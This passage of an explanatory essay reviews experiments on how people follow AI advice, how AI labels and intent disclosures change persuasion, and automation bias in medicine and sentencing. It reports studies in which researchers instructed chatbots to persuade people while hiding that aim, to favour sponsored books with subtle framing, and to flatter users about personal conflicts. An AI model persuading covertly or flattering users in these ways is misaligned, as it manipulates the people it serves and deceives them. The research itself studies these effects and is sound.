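Ikeda also found that a general fear of making wrong decisions predicted who changed their answer, but trust in AI did not. He measured change by asking people what they would have chosen without the advice. Since people in the 2022 trolley experiment were poor at judging this, his result is better evidence of who admits to being influenced than of who is influenced. His group without advice was also small and had answered all the tasks together, unlike the people he compared it with.

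### Newer systems

The contradictory verdicts on the trolley problem that participants read came from ChatGPT as it was in December 2022. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, which reports the follow-up experiment, notes that by the time of writing ChatGPT reliably recognised the dilemma and no longer took a side. Anyone who enters it today is therefore unlikely to get such verdicts.

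A model that recognises one textbook case may still give inconsistent advice on others. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports findings that language models favour inaction over action in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situations are logically identical. Advice with this bias depends on how the user words the question. Models also change from one version to the next, and Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026) call for continuous monitoring and public reporting of their moral reasoning.

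Researchers have since studied everyday dilemmas and live conversations. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three studies in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models persuaded them just as much. In the second, participants talked to a real model, and its persuasiveness did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy they judged it to be. Wolff, in a doctoral dissertation with four studies, likewise found no meaningful difference in persuasive effect between AI and human advisers. Some of those participants made a decision both before and after reading the advice, and they revised their first choice much more often when the advice opposed it.

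These results extend the older finding to more realistic settings. But they compare AI advisers with human ones, so it is still unclear how a label affects someone who would otherwise have no information about the source.

### Why people distrust AI moral advice and follow it anyway

People's stated opinions of AI moral advisers are much less favourable. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies by Myers and Everett with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted human advisers more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. They were especially wary of advisers who reasoned in a utilitarian way, and they expected AI to do so. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human adviser.

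The participants and questions differed between these studies, so the contrast might come from the samples. But distrust and influence also occur together in the same experiments. Both appeared in Landes and colleagues' work and in the follow-up trolley experiment, where participants gave ChatGPT less moral authority than a human adviser. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 participants in 12 countries, also reports that people trusted AI advisers less but shifted their judgments towards the AI's advice.

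One explanation is that people asked whom they would trust compare a machine with a human and prefer the human. In an advice task, they have a dilemma, one piece of advice and no human adviser to turn to, so they only decide what to do with that advice. Similarly, someone can prefer a doctor to a website and still act on the website's advice when no doctor is available.

In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) reported an earlier die-rolling experiment with 1,572 participants, which also found that AI advice to lie worked when people knew its source. They argued that people's desire for an excuse to lie for profit outweighs their aversion to algorithms. In the 2023 version, participants held themselves mainly responsible for what they reported, but they assigned about as much of the responsibility to an AI adviser as to a human one.

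The trolley problem involved no money, so an excuse for profit cannot explain the results there. Krügel's team suggests that people find a dilemma unpleasant and that any advice gives them an easy way out. The published version of their follow-up, *Justification optional*, is more tentative, saying only that advice "might" do so. The experiments did not measure distress or relief, so this explanation remains a guess, though it fits the finding that advice without reasons worked as well as advice with them.

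Whatever the explanation, surveys in which people say they distrust AI are poor evidence that a label will protect them.

### When moral influence is objectionable

Landes and colleagues distinguish being convinced by reasons, which can support a person's moral growth, from deferring to the adviser, which can prevent or even reverse it. If someone drops a joke they planned for a colleague's leaving party because a friend points out that it would humiliate him, they have gained a reason they can weigh, apply to the next party and explain to others. Someone who drops it only because the friend said it was wrong has no reason to apply when the next case is slightly different.

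On this account, the 2022 experiment is worrying because participants adopted an arbitrary stance. ChatGPT had argued both ways on the same question, and chance determined which answer each participant read. The result alone does not prove deference, because the trolley problem has serious arguments on both sides, and an undecided person who reads one can reasonably lean towards it. But if that explained the results, the advice should have had much less influence once the researchers removed the arguments, and it did not. When ChatGPT was named as the source, the gap between the groups was 54 points without arguments and 43 with them.

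In the participants' defense, a bare recommendation might prompt people to think of reasons for themselves. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, a model gave good reasons, patently absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than giving none, but absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People apparently consider what they are told and reject some of it, but accept whatever seems good enough.

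Krügel's team argues that people follow advice first and find it plausible afterwards. Among participants who followed advice that included an argument, those who believed it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who believed it came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6), although the text was the same. The researchers think that people made up for the chatbot's lack of authority by persuading themselves that its argument was good. They reject the reverse explanation, that people followed the advice because they found it plausible, arguing that random assignment had made the groups alike. But this comparison covers only participants who followed the advice, and they selected themselves into that group. If people follow a chatbot only when its argument convinces them, but follow a moral advisor more readily, the ratings would differ in the same way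 without any self-deception.

A new benefits officer may sensibly accept an experienced colleague's view of a hard case before being able to defend it, because the colleague has a record of good judgment and would give the same answer tomorrow. ChatGPT did not give consistent answers in December 2022. A more consistent chatbot's advice would not be arbitrary, but people would still defer to it. Such a chatbot could also spread one view very widely, and *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* warns that developers hold considerable power over moral judgments as a result.

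The influence did not necessarily make anyone's judgment worse. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl wrote in their January 2023 preprint, *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT "threatens to corrupt" users' judgment. The abstract of the journal article states that it "corrupts" their judgment. The trolley experiment cannot support the stronger wording, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer and participants judged one case, once, minutes after reading the advice. The die-rolling experiment comes closer to supporting it, since its participants lied more.

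In the benefits appeal, an officer might follow a recommendation on whether caring for a dying friend is good cause for leaving a job. The judgment is his own, even if the system suggested it first, if he can give the applicant a reason that he accepts and would apply to the next person with the same story. But he could also invent that reason after following the recommendation, and believe it. An agency could test for this as these experiments did, by giving officers the same practice files with opposite recommendations and counting how often their rulings follow the recommendation rather than the facts in the file.

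## Labels on persuasive AI: stating identity and stating intent

ChatGPT's answers to the trolley problem favored one side or the other more or less by chance, and nobody gained if a participant agreed with them. A political campaign or a shop that deploys a chatbot usually wants a particular result, and it can disclose that purpose as well as the AI's involvement. Researchers have tested both disclosures on persuasive AI. In politics, stating the purpose has worked better than stating that AI is involved, but similar warnings have had little effect elsewhere.

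### An AI label on a written argument

The trolley experiments had no group that read advice without being told its source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They had GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four little-discussed American policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected the factual errors by hand. Each of 1,601 Americans rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated the policy again. Some were told that an expert AI model had generated the message, some that a human policy expert had written it, and some were told nothing about its author.

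The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. With the AI label, the increase was 0.11 points larger than with no label (95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. The AI label also made no significant difference compared with the human label (−1.04 points, from −2.89 to 0.80).

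About 95 percent of readers who saw the label believed an AI had written the message, compared with 31 percent of those who saw no label. The label therefore changed what most readers believed about the author without measurably changing how much the message persuaded them. However, calling the model an expert may have made the message more persuasive, and a plainer label might have reduced its effect.

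Older participants were an exception. Among them, messages labelled as AI-generated were 3.13 points less persuasive than messages labelled as human-written. The comparison was with a human label, so it does not show that adding an AI label to an unlabelled message would protect older people. This was also the only difference found in tests of five characteristics, and it was barely significant after correction for the number of tests.

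Gallegos and colleagues (2025) chose their sample size to detect a difference of 3 points between the AI and human labels, according to the preprint. They could have missed a smaller effect, and they acknowledge that small effects can matter in an election.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment that compared the two disclosures. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each chatted with a chatbot about one of 60 policy proposals. The researchers chose proposals on which an earlier British experiment had found AI to be persuasive, and they presented the chat as campaign outreach. They instructed the chatbot to win support with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. The chatbot had no information on which disclosure a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to it.

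One group saw a plain chat window. Before chatting, another group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were talking to an AI chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The intent-disclosure group saw the same card with the added statement "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Their card also listed the position the chatbot would argue for and the methods it would use, disclosed that it had been instructed to hide its aim, and quoted its instructions.

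| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | Later said they had talked to an AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 98% |
| Identity | 13.1 points | 99% |
| Identity, intent and instructions | 6.3 points | 99% |

After adjustment for participants' initial views, the intent disclosure lowered persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the identity label alone (95 percent interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 issues, though the statistical method makes such agreement somewhat more likely by pulling the estimate for each issue towards the average.

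The study also shows how an equivalence test can establish that a label has almost no effect. The test starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as some limit, then checks whether the data rule that out. A non-significant difference is not enough to establish this, as the trolley experiment of 2022 illustrated.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their limit before collecting any data, at 3.7 points in either direction, or about 0.15 standard deviations based on how widely answers varied in a pilot. They then ran two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the label lowered persuasion by 3.7 points or more, and one to rule out that it raised persuasion by that much. Passing both at the 5 percent level means the 90 percent confidence interval is entirely between −3.7 and 3.7. The adjusted difference between the identity label and no disclosure was 0.06 points, with an interval from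 −1.97 to 2.08, so the label passed both tests.

Whether the reduction counts as negligible depends on the limit chosen for the test. A reduction of 3.7 points would be almost 30 percent of the chatbot's effect, which a campaign's opponents might not consider negligible. The interval supports a stronger conclusion than the test, because it indicates that a reduction of more than about 2 points, or a sixth of the effect, is unlikely.

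### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result with Friestad and Wright's 1994 theory of persuasion knowledge, which is the understanding people develop over their lives of how others try to persuade them. People become more critical when they recognise an attempt. A label that names only the source does not necessarily trigger this knowledge, but a statement of purpose can if the purpose was not already obvious.

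The participants' answers and messages fit this account. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.71 points higher than the identity-label group on questions about whether and how the chatbot had tried to influence them. They also reported arguing back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier. About 15 percent of them openly disagreed at least once in the chat, for instance by writing that they were not convinced, compared with 7 or 8 percent in the other groups.

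Participants answered the questions about persuasion knowledge and arguing back after they had given their final opinion on the policy. Someone who had not changed their mind might look back and conclude that they had resisted. The theory is therefore plausible, but the experiment did not directly test it. The data do not fit well with the simpler explanation that people who saw the warning stopped paying attention. Those people stayed longer in the chat and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

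### People who already know, and people who don't

Almost everyone in the experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot, whichever label they saw, if any. Nearly 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The identity label gave participants almost no new information, so its failure is weak evidence of how it would affect someone who mistook the chatbot for a person.

Studies that vary what people believe about the source come closer to that case. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, then had GPT-4o argue against it. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and told others they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other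 beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two descriptions.

The experiment tested whether the same arguments work when they seem to come from a person. Every group was given a description of the source, so it did not test the effect of adding a label. The deception also did not fully succeed. In comments afterwards, 45 percent of those told about an expert clearly described a human, and 21 percent suspected an AI.

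In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and got a different result. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when participants believed they were debating an AI, and by about 13 when they believed they were debating a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the reverse. They think the difference from the earlier study may come from the personal importance of health, or from growing wariness of chatbots, but tested neither explanation. They also excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. Such sceptics may be harder to persuade in general, so excluding them may have made the human label look more effective than it was.

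If Ballot's result holds up, telling people who mistake a chatbot for a person that it is an AI could remove nearly half of its influence. In this experiment that would have been a loss, because the chatbot was arguing people out of false beliefs.

### Where AI labels reduce belief

A label saying that AI made something is more clearly useful when the content's origin is part of the evidence. A photograph of a flooded street supports the claim that the street flooded only if someone took it there. By contrast, learning that a machine wrote an argument for importing cheaper drugs doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

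In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. These effects are about as large as the effect of the intent disclosure on political attitudes (0.25), although belief in a claim and support for a policy are different outcomes. The labels also made people somewhat less willing to share the posts.

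Findings on text are more mixed. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, cite work by Teigen and colleagues in which labelling political arguments as AI-generated could make them less persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research by Ji and Zhang on corrections of health misinformation. An "AI-written" label weakened the corrections, but strong arguments partly offset this. This may help explain the result of Gallegos and colleagues, whose messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. They suspect that a label would reduce an AI system's persuasiveness more if the system imitated a personal, human appeal.

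The label can also make readers doubt content that doesn't deserve it. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, readers doubt headlines with this label even when the headlines are true or written by a person, because they assume that AI did all the work. If a newsroom used AI to tidy up an accurate headline and disclosed this, readers would be less likely to believe a true story.

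### A warning that did little for shoppers

Disclosing a commercial purpose has been much less effective than disclosing a political one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers of eBooks to choose a book from a large catalogue, a random fifth of which they had secretly designated as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8 percent of participants chose a sponsored one, compared with 61.2 percent when the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose those books.

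In another condition, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and labeled each of those products "Sponsored". Even so, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, and the fall of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant.

Sample size explains part of this. With about 400 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of roughly 10 points or more, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. But the warning probably didn't halve the effect of the instruction to persuade. That instruction had added 34 points, so halving its effect would mean a reduction of 17. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95 percent interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. The researchers also tested persuasion without a warning in January 2026 and with one in February, in separate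 studies, so differences between the two groups of participants could have made the warning's effect look smaller or larger than it was.

The labels also differed in wording. The political card stated that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion, named the opinion, and showed that the chatbot would conceal this. The shopping label said that the chatbot would promote some products and identified them. Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. When the researchers asked participants whether the system had been biased and which books it had favoured, accuracy averaged only 35 percent among those who had seen the labels, compared with 18 percent among those who had not.

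A label on the sponsored book also missed much of what the chatbot was doing. The chatbot often added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two, and these tactics correlated more strongly with choosing a sponsored book than praise did. Shoppers who discounted the praise for a sponsored thriller would still have had little reason to pick a rival that the chatbot had made sound dull. The chatbot also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

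The two tasks gave people different reasons to resist. Participants in the political experiment had just stated an opinion, and the card disclosed an attempt to change it. Shoppers wanted a recommendation, and a book chosen at random to be sponsored might still suit them well. But defending an existing opinion cannot be the whole explanation, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the intent disclosure led opponents of a policy to argue back more than its supporters did.

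Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. An average on a 100-point scale picks up small changes in opinion that a choice between books can miss. If a warning cuts someone's enthusiasm for the sponsored book from 90 to 60, they will still choose it when no other book scores above 50. People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may also be reluctant to report that it did, which would exaggerate the benefit of the political card.

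These differences all occur together, so the two experiments cannot show which one matters most. A direct test would give shoppers a card like the political one, listing the chatbot's sales instructions. A result from the shopping experiment hints that this might help. Participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and they could choose again after the researchers explained the whole scheme. The share keeping the book then fell by about 5 percentage points, even among those who had already seen the warning and the labels. The explanation evidently had some effect beyond that of the warning and labels, though most of those who had kept their book still kept it.

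### Warnings about flattery and political bias

People may also fail to resist a chatbot because it agrees with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot was instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, and another version added that this had been shown to harm relationships.

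Both warnings made participants trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective. Neither significantly changed how far participants believed they were in the right, or whether they meant to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and some of their confidence intervals extend beyond it. For example, the stronger warnings could have reduced participants' belief that they were right by up to 0.19 or 0.20 standard deviations. A small benefit is therefore still possible, whereas the identity label in the political experiment passed its equivalence test.

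The warnings described how the chatbot might behave but left out that somebody had told it to take the user's side. They left participants feeling just as understood and cared for as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through that feeling more than through people's opinion of the chatbot. People can more easily recognise pressure in a campaign's attempt to change their mind than in a sympathetic reply.

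A warning that sets people against the chatbot can have more effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, chatted with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message, which also linked the head of OpenAI to that party, reduced ChatGPT's corrective effect by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40). Participants who read it wrote more and argued back more, as people did after the intent disclosure.

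By the standard of mainstream economics, this resistance left them worse informed. Among people who had strongly held a misconception, 34 percent of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest warning. A warning about the source, like a label that makes the officer distrust every recommendation, does not help people tell good advice from bad.

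### The limits of intent disclosure

The same problem applies to the political experiment. Halving a chatbot's influence protects people from a manipulative campaign, but it also makes a public health agency with good evidence less persuasive.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the intent disclosure only as a whole, so they cannot tell which part of it had an effect. The line saying that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim may have been the most alarming. A campaign that gave no such order would have less to disclose, so its disclosure might have less effect. The disclosure also did not remove the chatbot's influence, since people still moved 6.3 points towards its position.

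The study showed participants the card once and made them stay on the page. Even so, only 79 percent of those shown the intent disclosure correctly remembered it afterwards, whereas 98 percent of the other group remembered the AI label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect may fade as people get used to such cards, which the study could not test with a single conversation.

A disclosure of intent also helps only if it is accurate. The researchers could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had chosen them. A company might describe the same system as helping voters explore the issues, and users could not check this. Companies can also benefit from hiding their intent. When Salvi and colleagues told their shopping chatbot to hide its persuasive intent, it became less effective, but 40.7 percent of participants still chose a sponsored book, and very few could identify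 what the chatbot had promoted. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit. They suggest modeling them on the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they targeted the recipient.

Without enforcement, a campaign that discloses its intent is at a disadvantage. Participants who saw the intent disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it than those who saw only the AI label, although both groups had talked to the same chatbot. Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that did so were trusted less. A campaign that hides its instructions avoids these reactions and keeps its full influence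 as long as nobody finds out.

Some systems have no persuasive purpose to reveal. In the benefits appeal, the agency could truthfully tell the officer that it bought the system to clear a backlog, and he might then watch for hasty refusals. But the system missed the employer's email by mistake, and no statement of the agency's intent would have drawn the officer's attention to that email.

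## Over-reliance by people who know they are using AI

Like the benefits officer, most people who use an AI system at work know that they are using one. A doctor opens a diagnostic tool, a caseworker sees a risk score on her screen, and a recruiter starts from a ranked list of applicants. If they follow wrong advice, they do so knowing that it came from AI, and a clearer label would not have stopped them. Their behaviour is therefore a good test of whether disclosure is enough.

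### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequately checking it against other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, which can happen even when a doctor checks carefully but misses the error. A doctor who never checks shows automation bias but over-relies only when the system is wrong.

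Automation bias doesn't require laziness. Suppose the officer thinks that a recommendation is wrong with probability p and that a proper check would reveal an error with probability d. A wrong decision would cost him L, and the check costs him C. From his own point of view, checking is worthwhile only if

p × d × L > C

If one recommendation in ten is wrong, he would catch eight errors in ten by checking, and he spends 100 minutes correcting each wrong decision later, then a check saves him an average of 8 minutes (0.1 × 0.8 × 100), but reading the file properly takes 40. For the applicant, those 40 minutes are justified if a wrong refusal would lose her more than 500 minutes, about one working day. She stands to lose weeks of income, so the check is justified for her, but he decides whether to do it.

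The formula shows how the habit develops, even though nobody calculates this explicitly. Most recommendations are right, and each one that turns out well makes the next look safer, so the officer's estimate of p falls. His attention also falls because he rarely finds a fault. He may still open the file but skim past the employer's email, which lowers d. Long use can also weaken the skill that checking requires. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, became worse at detecting abnormalities without AI after using it routinely.

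People may also feel that they share responsibility with the system, which lowers L. Something similar may have happened in Kentucky, where judges deciding on bail already received algorithmic predictions about defendants. Albright studied 2011 to 2013, when the predictions stayed the same but the recommendations accompanying them changed. Adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, a plain-language account of the research. A judge who releases someone on a recommendation can point to it if the defendant commits another crime. The judges' decisions may have changed for this reason, or because the recommendations showed them how to read the predictions.

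### Errors planted in the advice

Real systems may err too rarely for an experiment to catch people following a mistake, so researchers plant mistakes in the advice. Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations, while the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

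Reviewers scored each physician's diagnoses and reasoning without knowing which recommendations the physician had seen. The average score was 84.9 percent with the original recommendations and 73.3 percent with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1 percent with the flawed ones.

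These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and only about 70 percent in each group did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who consulted it was probably even larger. The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), is dated about three weeks before the trial began, which makes it less likely that the researchers picked a favorable analysis afterwards.

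However, nobody in the trial worked without ChatGPT. A physician who missed a diagnosis after reading a wrong recommendation might have missed it anyway, so part of the 14-point gap measures how much good advice helped the first group. Half of the second group's recommendations were wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the trial is a poor guide to misdiagnosis rates in hospitals. It does show that physicians who knew about the AI and had trained to question it still did much worse when its advice was bad.

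Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger drop in an earlier experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the clearest estimate of the bias. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

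| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The same people rated mammograms with correct and incorrect AI suggestions, so differences between readers cannot explain the drop in accuracy. More experienced readers did better, presumably because they could see when a suggestion did not fit the image. Even so, the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong.

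Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, in which some doctors had help from a chatbot that supplied its own assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at telling these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and concluded that the doctors had not simply adopted what the chatbot wrote.

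The trial is reassuring about wholesale copying, but much less so about doctors following the chatbot's errors. If the chatbot's assessments usually matched what the doctors would have written anyway, adopting them would barely change the notes. The comparison would be very unlikely to reveal a doctor who followed one dangerous mistake among a hundred sound assessments. The trial also found no difference, but this is weaker evidence of similarity than an equivalence test could provide.

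### Professionals who ignore good advice

People who know they are using AI can also under-rely on it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) let 50 physicians use their usual reference sources and gave some of them a language model as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

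The physicians who had the model therefore got very little of the benefit it could have given them. Under-reliance in the strict sense means rejecting a correct diagnosis from the model, and some physicians may have done that. Others may never have seen a correct diagnosis, because a chatbot's answer depends on the prompt and some physicians may have been unused to writing prompts.

Bjelogrlic and colleagues also cite work by Cabitza and colleagues (2026) on systems that offer a second opinion, where ignoring correct advice was the more common and more damaging error. Their review suggests that novices tend to over-rely because they are worse at detecting mistakes, while experts may under-rely, as the professional forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues did.

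People may also stop following a system's advice after they see it make a mistake. Quartz described an older experiment in which 160 undergraduates made forecasts for scheduling hospital rooms, with advice from either a computer system or a human specialist. They trusted both equally at first. Halfway through the 14 rounds, the adviser gave faulty advice, and many of the students advised by the computer then ignored it. The officer could react the same way to the first wrong citation he notices, even if the next nine recommendations are sound.

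Pennsylvania's judges seem to have disregarded an algorithm almost entirely. A 2010 law required a risk assessment tool for sentencing, and the state took a decade to produce one. The sentencing commission's first analysis found that the tool had no impact on sentences. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a qualitative study, attributes this to resistance among judges, shaped partly by the organisations they work in. It adds that the tool may still have created hidden work for the probation department and kept some defendants in jail longer before trial.

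The judges in both states knew they were seeing an algorithm's output. Its recommendations changed judges' decisions in Kentucky, but the tool apparently changed nothing in Pennsylvania. Knowing that an algorithm is involved evidently does not determine how much a professional relies on it. An agency that wants appropriate reliance needs another way to influence it, and the easiest one to try is telling people more.

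### General warnings and *State v. Loomis*

A general warning that the system can be wrong, if it works, raises the officer's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong and gives him more reason to check. But it raises that estimate for every recommendation, including the sound ones.

One American court has made such warnings a legal condition. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man sentenced in Wisconsin challenged the use of COMPAS, commercial software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Scores of this kind were becoming common in the background reports that judges read before sentencing, according to *State v. Loomis*, a comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They also have to give independent reasons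 for the sentence. Any report that contains a score must caution the judge that:

- the software's maker has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the score;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot single out a high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the software classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
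- its makers developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give the score. They go well beyond a disclosure that AI is involved, and some describe specific weaknesses in the tool. But a judge who reads all five still does not learn whether a particular score is too high or too low. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, complained that the court had not understood COMPAS. It had asked the lawyers many questions about the software and received few answers, and it had refused to let the manufacturer submit a brief.

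Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, praised the court's analysis but doubted that judges could follow the instructions. He told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score would still make a minimum sentence or release much less likely.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the cautions in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They showed 50 past cases to 878 Americans with jury experience and asked them whether to grant bail. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions, and they became no better at identifying who would reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in simple language made essentially no difference.

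An opinion can shift too little to change the decision, as with the shoppers choosing a book. So an agency that only asked its officers whether a warning had made them think again could conclude that the warning worked, even though every applicant got the same result as before.

The researchers then told participants how accurate they had been and paid them for correct answers, which had a small effect of doubtful significance. When the researchers also added strong graphic warnings, participants followed the advice significantly less, but they discounted it more when it was closer to the truth. This misdirected distrust is worse than the general distrust in the 100-case example.

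The participants were lay people deciding on bail, whereas the court wrote its cautions for trained judges passing sentence. No published experiment appears to have tested the cautions on sitting judges. In the student thesis *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) found in Wisconsin corrections data that a defendant's COMPAS level may not correspond to sentence length, and inferred that judges depart from it. Possible reasons include the cautions, the ban on using scores to set the severity of a sentence, and the other facts a judge has to weigh, such as the seriousness of the crime.

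Some people have also suggested that disclaimers make readers trust AI more. Todkar (2026) reports in *The Transparency Trap* that some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest or aware of its limits. The evidence is thin. Fifty-two people, mostly men and highly educated, gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, but the published results compare trust only by subject and by persuasive wording, not with and without a disclaimer, so they don't show whether disclaimers increased trust.

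The paragraphs also contained no planted errors, so trusting them may have been reasonable. The measure of disclaimers' influence looks unreliable, because participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 from those who saw a banner. The evidence for the supposed paradox comes mainly from written comments. The paradox may be real, but showing that would require comparing people's trust in the same wrong answers with and without a disclaimer.

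Bo and colleagues had more success with their one-sentence reminder, but they tested it on logic questions that participants could check for themselves. In the bail experiment, participants had no way to check what a defendant would do over the next two years. A general warning seems to help only when the decision-maker can act on the doubt it raises.

### Accuracy figures

An accuracy figure gives people a number in place of a vague doubt. This can help those who misjudge how good a system is, but it can raise their trust as well as lower it. An officer who assumed that a third of the recommendations were wrong, and learns that only a tenth are, has less reason to open the file. That is an improvement if the officer had been ignoring good advice.

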